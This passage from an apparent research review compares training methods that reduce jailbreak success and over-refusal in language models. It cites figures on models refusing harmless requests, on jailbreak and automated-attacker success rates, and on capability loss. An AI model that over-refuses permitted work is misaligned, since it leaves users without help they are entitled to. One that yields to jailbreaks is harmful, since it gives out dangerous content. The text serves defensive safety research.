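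The pattern extends beyond text. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the Claude models had the highest refusal rates, which contributed to their low harm scores. *AOR-Bench* (2026) scored models that accept speech input on both errors together, and three averaged below 50 and six between 50 and 60. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of the harmless audio requests. These comparisons can't identify a cause because the models differ in data, size and training methods all at once, so changing one thing in one model is a better test.

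### Training models to ignore the wrapping

Consistency training directly targets changes in a model's behavior that don't depend on what the prompt requests. It uses pairs of prompts that make the same request, one plain and one with extra text that should not matter, and teaches the model to treat them alike.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. In the output-level version, the model answers the plain prompt, and the team fine-tunes it to give the same answer to the altered one. The activation-level version ignores the answers and minimises the distance between the model's activations on the two prompts:

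loss = average of ‖h(altered) − h₀(plain)‖²

Here h stands for the activations of the model being trained and h₀ for those of the original model. The average covers every layer and the tokens that the two prompts share at the end.

Before training, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 67.8% of the clearly harmful requests in ClearHarm when the team put them into jailbreak form. Output-level training cut this to 2.9%, but also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Activation-level training had almost no effect on over-refusal, but prevented far fewer jailbreaks. Gemini's results after training are averages over two harmful and two harmless sets of requests.

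| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-level | 38.1% | 11.7% |
| Output-level | 5.7% | 24.5% |

The output-level model refuses more readily than the activation-level model, but it also separates these particular prompt sets better. By a rough calculation, d′ is 2.3 after output-level training and 1.5 after activation-level training, while the threshold, c, is −0.4 and 0.4 respectively. The over-refusal rates are uncertain because the harmless sets had only 191 prompts in total. Part of the extra over-refusal also comes from the team's choice of settings, since milder settings produced less over-refusal but smaller gains in safety.

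In principle, this kind of training could reduce both errors, since a model that ignored irrelevant text would also stop refusing harmless requests because of it. Irpan and colleagues did not test this. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the altered one, so every example taught the model to refuse. They included no harmless requests that the model answered in plain form but refused when the surrounding text changed. The rise in over-refusal is therefore unsurprising and isn't evidence against a common cause.

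Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that fine-tuning on fixed answers teaches a model to memorise the form of the examples. In their version, the model writes its own reply to the altered prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain prompt, scores each token of that reply:

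δ = log p(token | altered prompt) − log p₀(token | plain prompt)

Here p is the model in training and p₀ is the frozen copy. A large δ means that the altered prompt made a token more likely, and training reduces δ. Because the model keeps writing new replies, training corrects its current mistakes.

The team trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on others, first with one fixed jailbreak attempt per request and then with an automated attacker that had up to 40 attempts. The table shows the share of requests for which an attack succeeded.

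| Model | Attempts | Before training | Fixed answers | Model's own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 31.6% | 0% | 0% |
| | Up to 40 | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 37.8% | 4.1% | 0% |
| | Up to 40 | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1 | 36.2% | 0% | 1.1% |
| | Up to 40 | 94% | 0% | 0% |

Repeated attempts can reveal a weakness that a single attempt misses. With fixed answers, Qwen3-4B appeared perfectly safe on one attempt but failed on a sixth of the requests when the attacker could keep trying. Retrying helped the attacker much less than it would if each try were independent. With a 4.1% chance of success on each independent try, an attacker would have an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 40 tries, but an attacker that learned from its failures reached only 12.0% against Qwen3-8B. The 4.1% and 12.0% figures come from tests with different prompts, so the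 comparison is loose, but it suggests that the trained model refused most requests on every attempt.

Han and colleagues give no over-refusal rates after this training, so only one of the two errors has figures before and after. They do report that gpt-oss-20b over-refused significantly more after training on fixed answers. Its score on a set of mathematics problems also fell from 90.6% to 6.8%, which makes its perfect safety record much less impressive. Training it on its own replies kept the score at 88.4%. But training the other models on their own replies lowered Qwen3-8B's mathematics score from 80.8% to 59.2% and made Qwen3-4B follow detailed instructions less reliably.

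The paper measures over-refusal only after separate training that taught models to volunteer safety warnings, so it doesn't show how the jailbreak training affected over-refusal. After the safety-warning training, Llama-3.1-8B's score on harmless prompts fell from 0.89 to 0.81, where a lower score means more over-refusal. The other two models' scores did not fall.

### Strengthening the link between harm and refusal

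If a model can detect harm without refusing, and refuse without detecting harm, tying the two signals together might reduce both errors. Chua and colleagues based their training method, HARC (harmfulness-and-refusal coupling), on this idea and on their measurements of the two directions.

For a harmful prompt, the main part of the loss is:

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine similarity between the activations at the end of the request and the harm direction, and p_ref is the similarity between the activations just before the reply and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the loss falls to zero once both similarities reach the target m, set at 0.5. For a harmless prompt, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes both similarities down to zero or below. HARC applies the same rules to the first 32 tokens of the reply, to give the model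 a second chance to detect harm. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

The table compares HARC with the original models and, for the two smaller ones, with ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts. The harm score covers four kinds of jailbreak. It is the average of a judge's ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1, although the paper calls it an attack success rate.

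| Model | Training | Harm score | XSTest refused | CoCoNot refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 0.43 | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.16 | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| | HARC | 0.09 | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 0.63 | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.26 | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| | HARC | 0.13 | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Original | 0.62 | 4.8% | 2.0% |
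| | HARC | 0.06 | 6.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Original | 0.52 | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| | HARC | 0.15 | 3.5% | 14.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a trade-off between jailbreaks and over-refusal. HARC avoided it in Qwen2.5-7B, where both errors fell on every measure, and mostly avoided it in Llama-3.1-8B. In the two large models, over-refusal rose on both sets of harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues say over-refusal stayed close to the original level, but Qwen2.5-72B's refusals of CoCoNot prompts rose more than fivefold.

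Coupling may not be the main reason for the improvement in Llama-3.1-8B. When the team removed the coupling terms and kept the other two, the average harm score over three kinds of jailbreak still fell from 0.49 to 0.23, and refusals of XSTest's safe prompts fell from 10.9% to 6.5%. Adding the coupling terms lowered these to 0.12 and 3.5%, though the further drop in refusals is only about seven prompts. Coupling mattered more in Qwen2.5-7B, where over-refusal was 9.6% without it, slightly above the original level, and 2.6% with it.

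Even the Qwen result shows only that one training run can reduce both errors. The loss raises the signals for harmful prompts and separately lowers them for harmless ones. Because each error is corrected separately, both would fall even if their causes were unrelated. Despite the method's name, no term in the loss depends on the harm signal and the refusal signal together. Training on harmful prompts alone would be more informative, because a drop in over-refusal could not then be due to training on harmless prompts.

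HARC only reduced Llama-3.1-8B's harm score from 0.35 to 0.29 on harmful requests disguised as code. These requests barely activate the harm direction, so the training had almost no signal to strengthen. Some jailbreaks therefore probably work because the model fails to recognise harm, and a stronger link between harm and refusal can't fix that.

Other defences also show that over-refusal can differ at the same level of safety. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compared two defences that performed equally well on HarmBench. One refused 66% of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts and the other 99%, while the original model refused 53%. If the defences had only moved the refusal threshold, their over-refusal rates should have been about the same. But both defences increased over-refusal, so neither removed a cause that it shares with jailbreaks.

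### Rewriting the refusals in the training data

*Refuse without Refusal* tests a suspected cause more directly, because it changes only the refusals in the training data, mainly their stock opening sentence. The table gives both errors for two of the models. Partial refusals count as refusals, and the last two columns come from the AdvBench and XSTest rates.

| Model and training refusals | AdvBench complied | MaliciousInstruct complied | XSTest refused | OKTest refused | d′ | c |
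|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | | | |
| Stock sentence and explanation | 2% | 2% | 61% | 59% | 1.77 | −1.17 |
| Explanation only | 2% | 6% | 29% | 40% | 2.61 | −0.75 |
| Explanation naming the action | 4% | 5% | 20% | 28% | 2.59 | −0.45 |
| **Mistral-7B** | | | | | | |
| Stock sentence and explanation | 1% | 0% | 51% | 45% | 2.30 | −1.18 |
| Explanation only | 4% | 6% | 25% | 23% | 2.43 | −0.54 |
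| Explanation naming the action | 6% | 8% | 17% | 15% | 2.51 | −0.30 |

Over-refusal fell by a similar amount in both models, but apparently for different reasons. Llama became clearly better at telling these requests apart without the stock sentence. In Mistral, most of the change came from a higher threshold for refusing. Its small rise in d′ could be a rounding effect, since a harmful compliance rate reported as "1%" could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. Mistral's harmful compliance rose from at most 1% to between 6% and 8%. This is still low, but it is a real loss of safety, and the paper's description of rare safety compromises fits Llama better.

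Moving the stock sentence from the start of the training refusals to the end also cut Llama's refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 61% to 40%, with almost no change in harmful compliance. Adding "Thank you for asking!" to the start of the explanations raised Llama's refusals of the safe prompts from 29% to 56%. Repeating the same opening across the training refusals seems to cause much of the over-refusal, whether or not that opening expresses a refusal.

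The effect also appeared without fine-tuning, when the team put example conversations in a Llama model's prompt. When the example refusals contained only explanations, the model answered 81% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 52% when they also had the stock sentence. Its compliance with AdvBench requests rose from 4% to 6%.

Removing the stock sentence roughly halved over-refusal but barely changed harmful compliance. Across four benchmarks of jailbreaks and other difficult harmful requests, average harmful compliance went from 21% to 20% in Llama and from 16% to 15% in Mistral. This is the best evidence that the two errors can have separate causes, because if the stock sentence caused both, removing it should also have made the models harder to jailbreak. Xue and colleagues' retraining on matched harmless examples also reduced over-refusal, but harmful compliance rose slightly.

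### Looking for a shared cause

None of these interventions varied spacing, padding or layout for both harmful and harmless requests, so noise could still be a shared cause of over-refusal and jailbreaks under such changes. The typing mistakes that David and colleagues tested are consistent with this explanation, since they changed refusals of harmful requests in both directions. But without a count of refusals of harmless requests, the prediction about over-refusal remains untested.

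Tests of a defence called SmoothLLM hint in the other direction. SmoothLLM alters the input in several ways and combines the results, which should average out some of the noise and so reduce both errors. When Cui and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-70B, the models refused slightly more of the toxic prompts, but also slightly more of the harmless ones. That looks more like a small drop in the refusal threshold than a reduction in noise. The test isn't decisive, because the alterations add their own noise and the toxic prompts were not in jailbreak form.

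The stock opening could also be a narrower shared cause. Besides encouraging over-refusal, it might make refusals fragile, since a stray space could disrupt the opening in Lin and colleagues' tests. If so, models trained only on explanations should over-refuse less and withstand stray spaces better. *Refuse without Refusal* did not test unusual spacing, but its models would be well suited to such a test.

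Consistency training could test more generally for a common cause. Researchers would train a model to respond the same way to a harmless request however it is formatted, then measure whether formatting still changed its answers to harmful requests. The training pairs would need as many changes towards refusal as towards compliance, so that the model didn't just learn to answer more. If a shared sensitivity to formatting causes both over-refusal and harmful compliance, training on harmless requests should also reduce harmful compliance under unusual formatting. If over-refusal falls and harmful compliance stays the same, the two errors probably need separate fixes.
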